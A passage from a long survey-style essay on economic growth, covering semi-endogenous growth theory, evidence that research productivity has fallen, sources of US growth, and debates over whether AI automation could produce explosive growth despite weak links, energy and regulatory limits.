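Output could still fund machines and research, but that feedback loop was weaker. With a fixed number of workers, each additional machine adds less than the last because workers eventually have no time to run more of them. Research also has diminishing returns. Davidson argues that capital and technology without extra people were not enough to keep growth accelerating, and that the frontier economies settled into steady growth, with a growing number of researchers just offsetting the rising difficulty of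 research.

Roodman adds that falling returns to research don't by themselves rule out acceleration. Growth can still speed up as research gets harder, provided that each rise in output brings in enough extra researchers, as it apparently did before the transition.

The timing fits the leading economies, where growth stopped rising within a few decades of the break. It fits the world less well, because world population growth kept rising until 1968. Presumably most of the additional people were born in countries where few had the schooling or equipment to do research at the frontier, so they added little new technology. The transition removes a reason for growth to speed up, but it doesn't explain why growth hasn't slowed down.

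### Semi-endogenous growth

Jones's answer is semi-endogenous growth theory. It is endogenous because it explains technological progress by the work of researchers, and only "semi" because the growth in their numbers ultimately comes from population growth, which the theory takes as given. The version in Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, has one central equation:

growth rate of technology = R^λ / A^β.

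R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and equals 1 if doubling research effort doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, each 1 percent improvement in technology takes more work than the one before.

For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. That gives the long-run rule

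growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort / β.

For example, in the American data used in Fernald and Jones's *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), the stock of ideas grew by 1.61 percent a year and research effort by 4.2 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.38, so if λ is 1, β is about 2.6. This means each 1 percent improvement in technology makes the next one about 2.6 percent harder to achieve.

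A one-off rise in research raises the level of technology permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled and then resumed growing by 4.2 percent a year, technology would at first grow twice as fast, by 3.2 percent a year. But faster progress would also use up the easier ideas faster, and half of the boost would be gone after about ten years. Growth would eventually return to 1.6 percent, with technology 30 percent higher than it would have been without the doubling (2^0.38 = 1.30).

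Suppose instead that research effort starts growing by only 1 percent a year. The long-run growth rate of technology falls to 0.38 percent, and technology growth gets halfway to that rate in about 21 years. If research effort stops growing, technology growth eventually falls almost to zero, however high the level of effort.

The same mechanism could explain the steadiness. When technology gets ahead of research effort, new ideas get harder to find and growth slows. When it falls behind, growth picks up again. How fast growth returns to its long-run rate depends on β. Jones calculates that if technology is growing by 2 percent a year and its long-run rate is 1 percent, growth falls halfway to that rate in 14 years if β is 3, and in 203 years if β is 0.2.

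But the theory still relies on population growing exponentially. Jones defends this as the most natural place for the assumption, since people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Roodman replies that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed much the same. Part of Jones's answer is that ideas cross borders, so no country's growth depends mainly on its own population. Singapore, for example, grows partly through ideas invented elsewhere. The other part is that the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, if a rising share of people become researchers.

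### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Romer's original model implies that β is zero, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed percentage growth rate for ever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing growth by research effort. They call this ratio research productivity, and it should stay flat if Romer's model is right.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues measure the output of research for the whole American economy as average TFP growth in each decade. The input is national spending on "intellectual property products", mostly research and development but also software, books, music and films. They divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of highly educated workers it could have hired. If spending rises tenfold and graduate pay fivefold,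 research effort has doubled.

Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort measured in this way rose 23-fold, or by 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth ended somewhat lower. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, mostly because effort rose. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. At this rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort roughly every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

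Defenders of constant research productivity responded to aggregate figures like these by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so total research could rise while research on each product stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at single technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for over four decades, or around 35 percent growth a year. But by the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity for seeds, for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined.

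Jones converts some of these results into values of β:

| Area | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.1% | about 3 |
| Computer chips | 6.8% | about 0.2 |
| Corn and soybeans | about 5% | about 6 or 7 |

Chips have the steepest fall in research productivity but by far the lowest β, because β measures that fall relative to the progress made. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, which is small compared with the 35 percent annual growth in chip density. Chip research got harder quickly mainly because the industry made so many improvements.

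Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticized the paper at length in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). Much of their criticism concerns what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, the productivity of chip researchers rose about 64,000-fold. Guzey and colleagues also call the paper inconsistent because its medical case study counts years of life gained while its crop study uses percentages, even though crop yields rose in a straight line too.

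Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit, and that their claim is about exponential growth. If even a straight-line rise requires exponentially more research, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. The OECD also treats the choice of metric as central to the dispute. The critics are right that the title overstates the paper's findings, which can't show whether scientists today have fewer good ideas. But the reply is sufficient for explaining growth rates, because they are percentages.

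Guzey and colleagues also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though nobody thinks Italian technology went backwards. Such discrepancies are a serious problem for short periods and single countries, but less serious over seventy years in the United States, where research effort rose so much that measured TFP growth would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to reverse the result.

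The chip estimate is less reliable than its fame suggests. When Bloom and colleagues leave out the research that chip firms do on other things, the estimated rise in the number of researchers shrinks from 18-fold to 8-fold over 43 years, which is still growth of about 5 percent a year. Guzey and colleagues can remove the rest of the rise only by making several more guesses, for example that the industry lost its best people to software, and even they find it implausible that the true number of researchers stayed constant.

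As research expands, it has to recruit people who are less suited to it, so the average ability of researchers falls. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) use earnings data to estimate this effect and attribute a substantial part of the decline in research productivity to it. The effect lasts only while the share of people in research is rising. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, β is lower than Jones's figure of 3, and growth in the number of researchers will produce more long-run growth than he calculates.

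A newer paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), accepts that growth has become harder to achieve but disputes that ideas have become harder to find. It tracked patenting by all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and firms whose patenting grew faster still had faster growth in labour productivity, by about as much as before. But firms' average growth, after accounting for patenting, declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms may have become more willing to file them, but their steady link to productivity suggests that they have not become worthless. This evidence suggests that something other than research may be holding back growth. Even so, the United States does far more research than it used to and gets no more growth from it.

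### Where American growth came from

Semi-endogenous theory implies that all growth in living standards ultimately comes from population growth, but Jones attributes only a small share of recent American growth to it. He breaks down by source the growth in US output per person, which has been about 2 percent a year since the 1950s.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
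| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Capital is missing because it grew in step with output, so Jones credits its contribution to whatever raised output in the first place.

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, slightly less than a year per decade. A year of school typically raises pay by 5 to 7 percent, so this increase added roughly half a percentage point to growth each year. The share of Americans in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent after 1950 as more women took jobs.

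The allocation figure mostly reflects falling discrimination. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, and the only job a private firm offered her was as a legal secretary. In 1960, white men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers; by 2010 they made up 60 percent. Jones cites one study that estimates the gain from such changes at 0.3 percentage points a year, a number he says he simply "pencils in". Another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at allocating resources, though much of that may be measurement error.

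That leaves 1 point for new ideas, which Jones splits between population and the share of people doing research. He assumes that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises technology by a third of 1 percent, close to the 0.38 in the earlier example. With the labour force growing by 1 percent a year, population contributes 0.33 points. He puts this at around 20 percent of total growth, though it works out to 17 percent. He attributes the rest of the 1 point to the rising research share, which he doesn't measure separately here. If the assumed fraction were a half, population and the research share would contribute half a point each. The exact split is uncertain, but under either assumption most of the growth came from sources other than population.

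None of those other sources can rise forever. People can't spend more than their whole lives in school, and the shares of people at work and in research can't exceed 100 percent. Once talent and resources are in their best uses, there is nothing more to gain from moving them. When all these sources have stopped rising, only the contribution of population remains, and growth in living standards falls from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent.

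Some of the slowdown has already begun. Americans born in recent decades get slightly less schooling than those born in the 1970s, who averaged almost 14 years. Growth in American research employment fell from 3.4 percent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1 percent in 2003–18. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia nearly removes the decline, but it is unclear how much Chinese research in that period advanced the frontier and how much was catching up.

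Even 0.3 percent growth requires the population to keep growing by 1 percent a year. In 2015–20, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, below the 2.1 needed to keep population stable. If the number of researchers eventually shrinks, the same equation implies that technology approaches a ceiling. For example, if β is 3, technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, and the research workforce starts shrinking by 1 percent a year, technology never rises more than 59 percent above its starting level. Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually shrinks toward zero.

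Much of the world's talent is also unused. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people were researchers when Jones wrote. He thinks the development of China, India and other countries could multiply research effort three- to sevenfold, which would add perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 points of growth a year for a century. Women were less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and he cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 points. Adding both to the 0.3 from population gives roughly 0.8 to 1 percent a year, which seems more reasonable for this century than 0.3 alone.

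### A law, a coincidence or a plateau

The two best-known explanations of how a stable mechanism could have held growth near 2 percent for a century fit the evidence poorly. In Romer's model, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so a 23-fold rise in research should have produced a 23-fold rise in growth. In a 2018 interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues, Romer said that Jones was right to insist on diminishing returns. Lucas's model assumes that children whose parents have twice as much skill learn twice as much in each hour of school, but Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. The model also implies that growth should have accelerated as schooling expanded.

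*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer and more promising explanation. In its model, firms improve a technology until they run out of ideas and close, and new firms then enter with a different technology that still has room for improvement. Growth continues even though each technology eventually stops improving. This would explain the case studies of chips and seeds, but an explanation of this kind must also account for why the economy as a whole now needs so much more research than in the 1930s.

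If American output per person keeps growing by 2 percent a year, it will be 2.7 times its present level in fifty years. Philippon's additive model, in which TFP rises by a constant amount each year, also assumes a stable pattern, but it predicts that growth will gradually slow. If the postwar trend continues under this model, growth in output per worker would fall from about 1.3 percent a year today to 0.9 percent in fifty years, when output per worker would be 1.7 times its present level.

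Jones's accounting supports a second reading, in which growth stayed steady largely by coincidence, because schooling, women's employment and research happened to rise at rates that together offset slowing population growth. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, similarly suggests that growth might have slowed without electricity and the computer, which would explain why these inventions had no visible effect on the growth rate.

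A coincidence lasting 150 years is less unlikely than it seems, because the growth rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 percent between periods, and several of the trends behind it were slow and lasted most of a century. On this reading, American growth should drift down toward 1 percent or less. If it fell in a straight line from 1.3 to 0.3 percent over fifty years, output per person would rise by about half. This explanation is hard to test, because Jones allows that the temporary sources of growth could continue for another 50 or even 100 years, so a few more decades of 2 percent growth would not refute it.

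Roodman wants to keep a third possibility open, that the century of steady growth is a pause in a much longer acceleration. The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues for this view on the grounds that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and the second effect was stronger over most of history. It therefore treats the recent slowdown as the exception.

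The forecast without AI depends on why growth stopped accelerating. If the cause was bad luck, growth should start rising again on its own, but over sixty years of data already count against that. If the cause was that higher output no longer led to more people, acceleration can't resume until higher output leads to more researchers in some other way. Birth rates show no sign of that, so this explanation also implies a slow decline in growth without AI, much as Jones predicts.

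The view that steady growth was a coincidence has the most support, because the main factors it relies on are visible in the data and some have already started to fade. Without AI, American output per person seems more likely to grow by 1 to 1.5 percent a year over the next few decades than to return to 2 percent growth. Under the demographic explanation, this forecast holds only as long as people remain the scarce input to research.

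## Could AI raise growth far above its historical rate?

AI could raise growth far above its historical rate if it did nearly all the work that now requires people. In that case, standard growth models allow growth of 30 percent a year or more, and even some economists who doubt that a boom is near accept this. The main dispute is over how quickly the last essential human tasks will be automated. If automation continues at its past pace, AI will add only about half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2075.

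### The argument for explosive growth

The feedback loop between ideas and population broke around 1880, when richer people began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that AI could take the place of population growth in this loop. Higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

A simple production function shows why this matters. Economists often write output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

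where A is technology, K is capital, L is labour, and α is about 0.4. Doubling the machines alone multiplies output by only 2^0.4, or 1.3, because the same number of workers has to run them. Doubling machines and workers together doubles output, but no country can double its workforce by investing more. If AI systems and robots could do the workers' tasks, it could, because factories would build the new workers. Labour would become an accumulable input. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe this as letting capital "self-replicate", and find that it typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income.

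With fixed technology, growth might be fast but steady, since doubling the inputs doubles output, which can be reinvested to double the inputs again. Growth accelerates when research also improves technology. Erdil and Besiroglu draw on Bloom and colleagues for an estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises technology by 0.32 percent. Doubling research along with all other inputs then multiplies technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25, and output by about 2.5. Each round of investment therefore raises output more than proportionally, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

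Some inputs, such as land, can't be built. If the inputs that can be built have a combined exponent of a in the production function, doubling both those inputs and research multiplies output by 2^(a + 0.32). Output therefore more than doubles if a is above 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes this threshold from Erdil and Besiroglu. Growth could thus accelerate even if fixed inputs had an exponent of nearly a third.

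With these numbers and no fixed inputs, however, increasing returns alone would take more than a century to raise growth from 3 percent a year to 30 percent. A forecast of explosive growth within a few decades depends more on how cheaply AI workers can be made. Suppose an AI worker costs 100,000 dollars, including its chips, power supply and tools, and produces 100,000 dollars of output a year. If its owners reinvest 40 percent of that output and a tenth of the AI workforce wears out each year, the workforce and its output grow by 30 percent a year without any new ideas. If each AI worker costs 400,000 dollars instead, the same reinvestment only replaces those that wear out, and output doesn't grow.

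So the argument holds only if AI and robots can do nearly all essential tasks, including physical ones, at a low cost relative to what they produce. Research also has to keep producing results roughly as it has so far, and governments have to allow all this.

Davidson adds a simpler argument that doesn't depend on any particular model. Growth has risen greatly before, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

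### How likely its proponents thought it was

In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He estimated a better than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive soon enough, and the same chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that AI that drives growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year had about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80 percent chance by 2100. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

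These forecasts are several years old, and rapid progress in AI since then is a reason to raise the first of Davidson's two probabilities. It is much weaker evidence about the second, which concerns how an economy would respond. Recent views still differ widely. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor forecast that growth would reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Korinek and colleagues modelled growth of 15 percent in 2030 as an extreme case but attached no probability to it.

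### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects weak links, essential tasks that are hard to improve, to delay most of the gain. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made a rubber seal brittle. Improving the other parts would not have prevented the explosion. Michael Kremer based a theory of economic development on the same accident. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already applied the weak-link idea to AI, arguing that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

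Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write output as

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Yᵢ is the output of task i and αᵢ is its weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so making Yᵢ infinite turns its term into zero. The remaining tasks then determine output, which stays finite. If the tasks that become unlimited account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

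(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1 percent. They put cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, at about a third of GDP. At that σ, making all of it free and unlimited would raise GDP by 19 percent.

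That seems very little. One reason is that the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, which assumes that the programmers and office workers whom AI replaces add nothing elsewhere. In reality, many of them would find other work. At the opposite extreme, where all the freed workers and equipment are equally useful in the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ) and the gains are much larger.

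| Tasks made unlimited | Other tasks unchanged, σ = 0.3 | Freed inputs move, σ = 0.3 | Other tasks unchanged, σ = 0.5 | Freed inputs move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2.9% | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| Cognitive labour (33%) | +19% | +78% | +50% | +125% |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |

The actual gain presumably lies between these extremes, and closer to the lower one at first, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. Weak links keep the gains from partial automation finite, but not necessarily small. A gain of 78 percent over 15 years would add almost 4 percentage points to yearly growth, which would be well short of explosive growth but still unlike anything in the American record.

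The best historical evidence for weak links is the computer. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told how cheap computing would become. Many would surely have expected more than another half-century of 2 percent growth.

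Spending patterns support the same view. If computing could easily replace everything else, buyers would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as its price collapsed. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows that information technology's share of the American economy stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025, because prices fell about as fast as use expanded. This is strong evidence about machines that need a human user, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace the user.

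Weak links also help explain why AI hasn't eliminated the occupations that seemed most exposed to it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of American employment, but could do all the work in only about 1 percent of jobs.

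### Simulating a future with weak links

Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm replaces workers with machines at a task when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only later, as the machines improve faster than people. In the American private business sector, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's since 1950. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. At a talk in February, the two attributed around half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

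Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines a great deal but people by only 0.5 percent a year. As machines improve, they become cheaper than workers at more tasks. That raises output, which pays for more research, in a loop they call a flywheel.

One version of the simulation continues the past pattern of automation. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where TFP has grown by almost 13 percent a year since 1987. The results have changed with each revision. "Trend" in the table is what income per person would be if growth stayed constant.

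| Version | Past pattern continues | Whole economy behaves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | Output 4% above trend in 2040, 19% in 2060 | – |
| March 2026 draft | Income 13% above trend in 2060; growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Growth of 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040; infinite income around 2060 |
| May 2026 slides | Income 15% above trend in 2060; growth of 2.6% instead of 2.5% | Growth of 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |

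Even in the fast version, income takes about 40 years from the 2020 start to become infinite, because people remain essential long after machines have taken over most tasks.

The forecasts for the next few decades are fairly stable across the versions. The distant future is not, and the reason is a quantity called Φ, which measures the strength of the flywheel. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth per person eventually settles at

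Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. The March draft gives a Φ of 2.06 for the computer version and 0.95 for the other. With population growing by 1 percent a year, 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to approach it. A Φ of 0.90 would imply 9 percent, and a population that had stopped growing would imply none at all. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the flywheel above the threshold for an explosion even without the computer industry's pace. A modest revision was therefore enough to remove the explosion from their main forecast, with little effect on the figures for 2060.

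Both versions have variants in which people always keep about 3 percent of tasks. In that case, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If the past pattern of automation continues, that case can't be distinguished from full automation for about 75 years.

### How reliable is the automation rate?

The main weakness is how Jones and Tonetti measured past automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in various years. By this method, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and in their January draft they warned that it was the weak link in their results. ChatGPT's estimates are a fragile basis for the result because it depends heavily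 on them. When Jones and Tonetti halve the estimated rate of automation, the advantage of machines over people in yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Their equations also show how fast automation would have to become. When capital's share of income is steady, and leaving aside changes in productivity that have nothing to do with automation, growth in output per person is

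0.5% + x / (1 − σ),

where x is the rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks each year. The table uses their σ of 0.3.

| Yearly fall in the human share of tasks | Time for the share to halve | Growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US private business) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4% (computer industry) | 17 years | 6.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29% |

The figure in the first row is higher than actual growth, partly because other factors reduced productivity over the period. Explosive growth would require the share of tasks done by people, now around a fifth, to halve roughly every three and a half years, which is more than ten times the historical pace. Whether AI can achieve this depends on what AI and robots can do, which the weak-links formula doesn't predict.

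### What the critics say

Bayesian Investor makes essentially this objection. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early for AI that can learn many kinds of work to have had much effect. The post accepts that weak links will remain but doubts that they will involve human labour. If they don't, the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building, for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and thinks the remaining work on robots is mostly ordinary engineering.

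That timetable is a guess, and progress on cognitive tests is poor evidence for it. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. But the criticism of the calibration is fair, because a model whose automation rate is set from the past century's data will show automation continuing at about that pace, at least at first.

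Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds nothing specific to AI in the January draft. The draft's model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together, so research can't focus on the tasks that hold everything else back. In practice, companies would have a strong incentive to focus on those tasks because, as Jones himself says, weak links earn high returns. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, and allowing for AI that improves AI. He doubts that the parameters of research will stay the same once AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. These are only proposals, though, and Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

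Some newer models include feedback between research and automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and others in which growth can go to infinity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Korinek and colleagues omit some of this feedback, so they describe their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when automated AI research would keep accelerating. More capable AI systems can do more of the research, but capability gains alone aren't enough for an explosion, even inside an AI company. The systems must also become more efficient, so that the same chips can run more of them. Without these efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth if ideas get harder to find. Progress also slows if the set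 of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

The Foundation for American Innovation criticizes the argument for explosive growth more broadly. It expects the estimated return to research of 0.32 to fall towards zero with vast numbers of AI researchers, unless there is a major breakthrough. This could happen, because the estimate comes from an economy in which research effort grew by only about 4 percent a year. The foundation also argues that increasing returns in one industry don't carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza don't help with those. This argument applies to a boom in a single product, but is less convincing for AI systems that could switch from making pizza to making hamburgers.

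Its third objection is that output needs buyers, and that production would grow faster than consumption if owners kept reinvesting their income in machines. But GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so an economy that builds power plants and robots can grow very fast for some time. The objection is stronger in the long run, when people have to want what the machines produce.

### What economists expect over the next decade

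Most estimates for the next ten years are far below explosive growth. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over the decade. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that he lowers this bound to under 0.53 percent because AI learns tasks poorly when they depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

The estimated gain is roughly the assumed share of the economy that AI affects times the assumed average cost saving there. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that Acemoglu limits AI's reach to about 5 percent of output, so his gain of 0.66 percent implies savings of about 13 percent. If AI instead halved costs in half of the economy, the gain would be 25 percent over the decade, or 2.3 percent a year. Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024, and a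 limit of 5 percent looks increasingly hard to defend as AI takes on longer and more varied work.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. They estimate that AI will raise TFP growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's calculation, according to Jones and Tonetti. AI Frontiers reports estimates of about 0.5 points a year from the OECD and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a much lower projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035.

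Korinek and colleagues reproduce most of this range with one model by varying how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it saves. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. All three scenarios use a σ of 0.5, so weak links are present even in the extreme one. Rapid automation can evidently produce growth of 15 percent a year for a while despite these weak links.

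AI companies are investing as if they expect growth well above the low estimates. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who assume that technology firms build data centres until another one would earn no profit. On that assumption, the planned spending implies that GDP will be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher by 2030. This range is too wide to be a useful forecast, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before, so the calculation is better evidence of what the companies believe than of what will happen.

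### Energy, rules and experiments

Land and natural resources may still limit growth even if human skill does not. Conversable Economist stresses that AI won't create more of either. Growth of 30 percent a year would multiply output nearly 14-fold in a decade, so even if each unit of output needed only half as much energy, energy supply would have to grow sevenfold. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says that even a century of ordinary growth, enough to make the economy about 30 times larger, would require profound changes in how people use resources. At 30 percent a year, those changes would have to happen within 13 years. AI might help by improving solar cells and reactors, but the necessary mines and power lines would have to be built first.

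Regulation can keep a human task essential even after machines can do it. AI Frontiers gives the example of medical imaging, where a hospital that wants to use AI must deal with device approval, malpractice liability and insurance codes. The EU also classifies medical AI as high-risk. Electricity took about 40 years to spread through the economy and computers about 20. AI may shorten the process by handling some of the paperwork. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that checking AI's work will be the last weak link. If people must still verify 1 percent of the work, their time limits how much of the other 99 percent anyone can safely use.

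Physical tasks also limit how fast research can go. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however quickly AI designs the drug. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's effect on innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks slow research. They leave out rapid advances in robotics, which could ease this limit, and stop at 2030 largely for that reason.

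These limits don't rule out a large acceleration, but they make 30 percent growth worldwide much harder to reach than 10 percent growth in a rich country with plenty of energy and permissive rules.

### What the historical record can test

The steady American growth rate doesn't favor either side, because both expect growth to stay moderate while people do essential work. But it is evidence against the cruder claim that any sufficiently impressive technology speeds up growth, since a 100-million-fold improvement in computing didn't do so.

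The historical record is most informative about research, and the two sides hardly disagree there. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises technology by 0.32 percent, and Jones and Tonetti assume about 0.33 percent. Falling research productivity therefore can't explain why their forecasts differ so much.

The record also supports the weak-links argument, since computing became abundant without coming to dominate the economy. But every estimate of how well machines substitute for people comes from an economy in which people still did many essential tasks, so these estimates are weak evidence about an economy in which people do almost none of them.

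Most of the disagreement is about the speed of automation. Historical data suggest that the human share of tasks halves about every 40 years, or every 17 if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Those who expect explosive growth think AI will break that pattern, so citing it against them assumes they are wrong. New data could test their claim well before 2040. AI Frontiers proposes watching whether AI spreads into heavily regulated work such as health care, whether pay gaps between occupations narrow, and whether patents per dollar of research start to rise. In May 2026 it found that fewer than 10 percent of firms in most American industries had adopted AI, and it saw no upturn in scientific productivity. These findings favoured the low forecasts at that point.

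The ten-thousand-year record is the only evidence from a time when population, capital and technology all responded to output. Growth sped up in that period, as the argument for explosive growth requires, but it depended on a growing population, and people take about twenty years to raise. An economy could grow faster if factories could build machines to do the work of people. How much faster would depend on what those machines cost and what they could do, and no historical series measures either.

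## Would GDP and life expectancy show a transformation early?

GDP would show explosive growth almost as soon as it began, because 30 percent a year is far outside the normal range. A modest acceleration would take much longer to confirm, and some of the greatest benefits and dangers of a new technology might never appear in GDP. Life expectancy would probably respond later than GDP, since treatments have to pass trials before they save many lives. Steady figures are therefore good evidence that explosive growth is not under way, but only weak evidence that it won't begin in the next few years.

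### What GDP leaves out

The best-known demonstration of what GDP misses concerns artificial light. In the mid-1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured the light from 9 kilograms of burning wood, according to BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He also measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated what a fixed amount of light had cost since Babylonian times. He found that conventional price indexes understate growth in the output of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

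The error arises because statisticians usually track the prices of goods such as candles and bulbs instead of the price of the light they give. When households switch from candles to gas lamps, a conventional index follows the price of candles before the switch and the price of gas afterwards, but leaves out the saving from the switch itself, which is often the largest.

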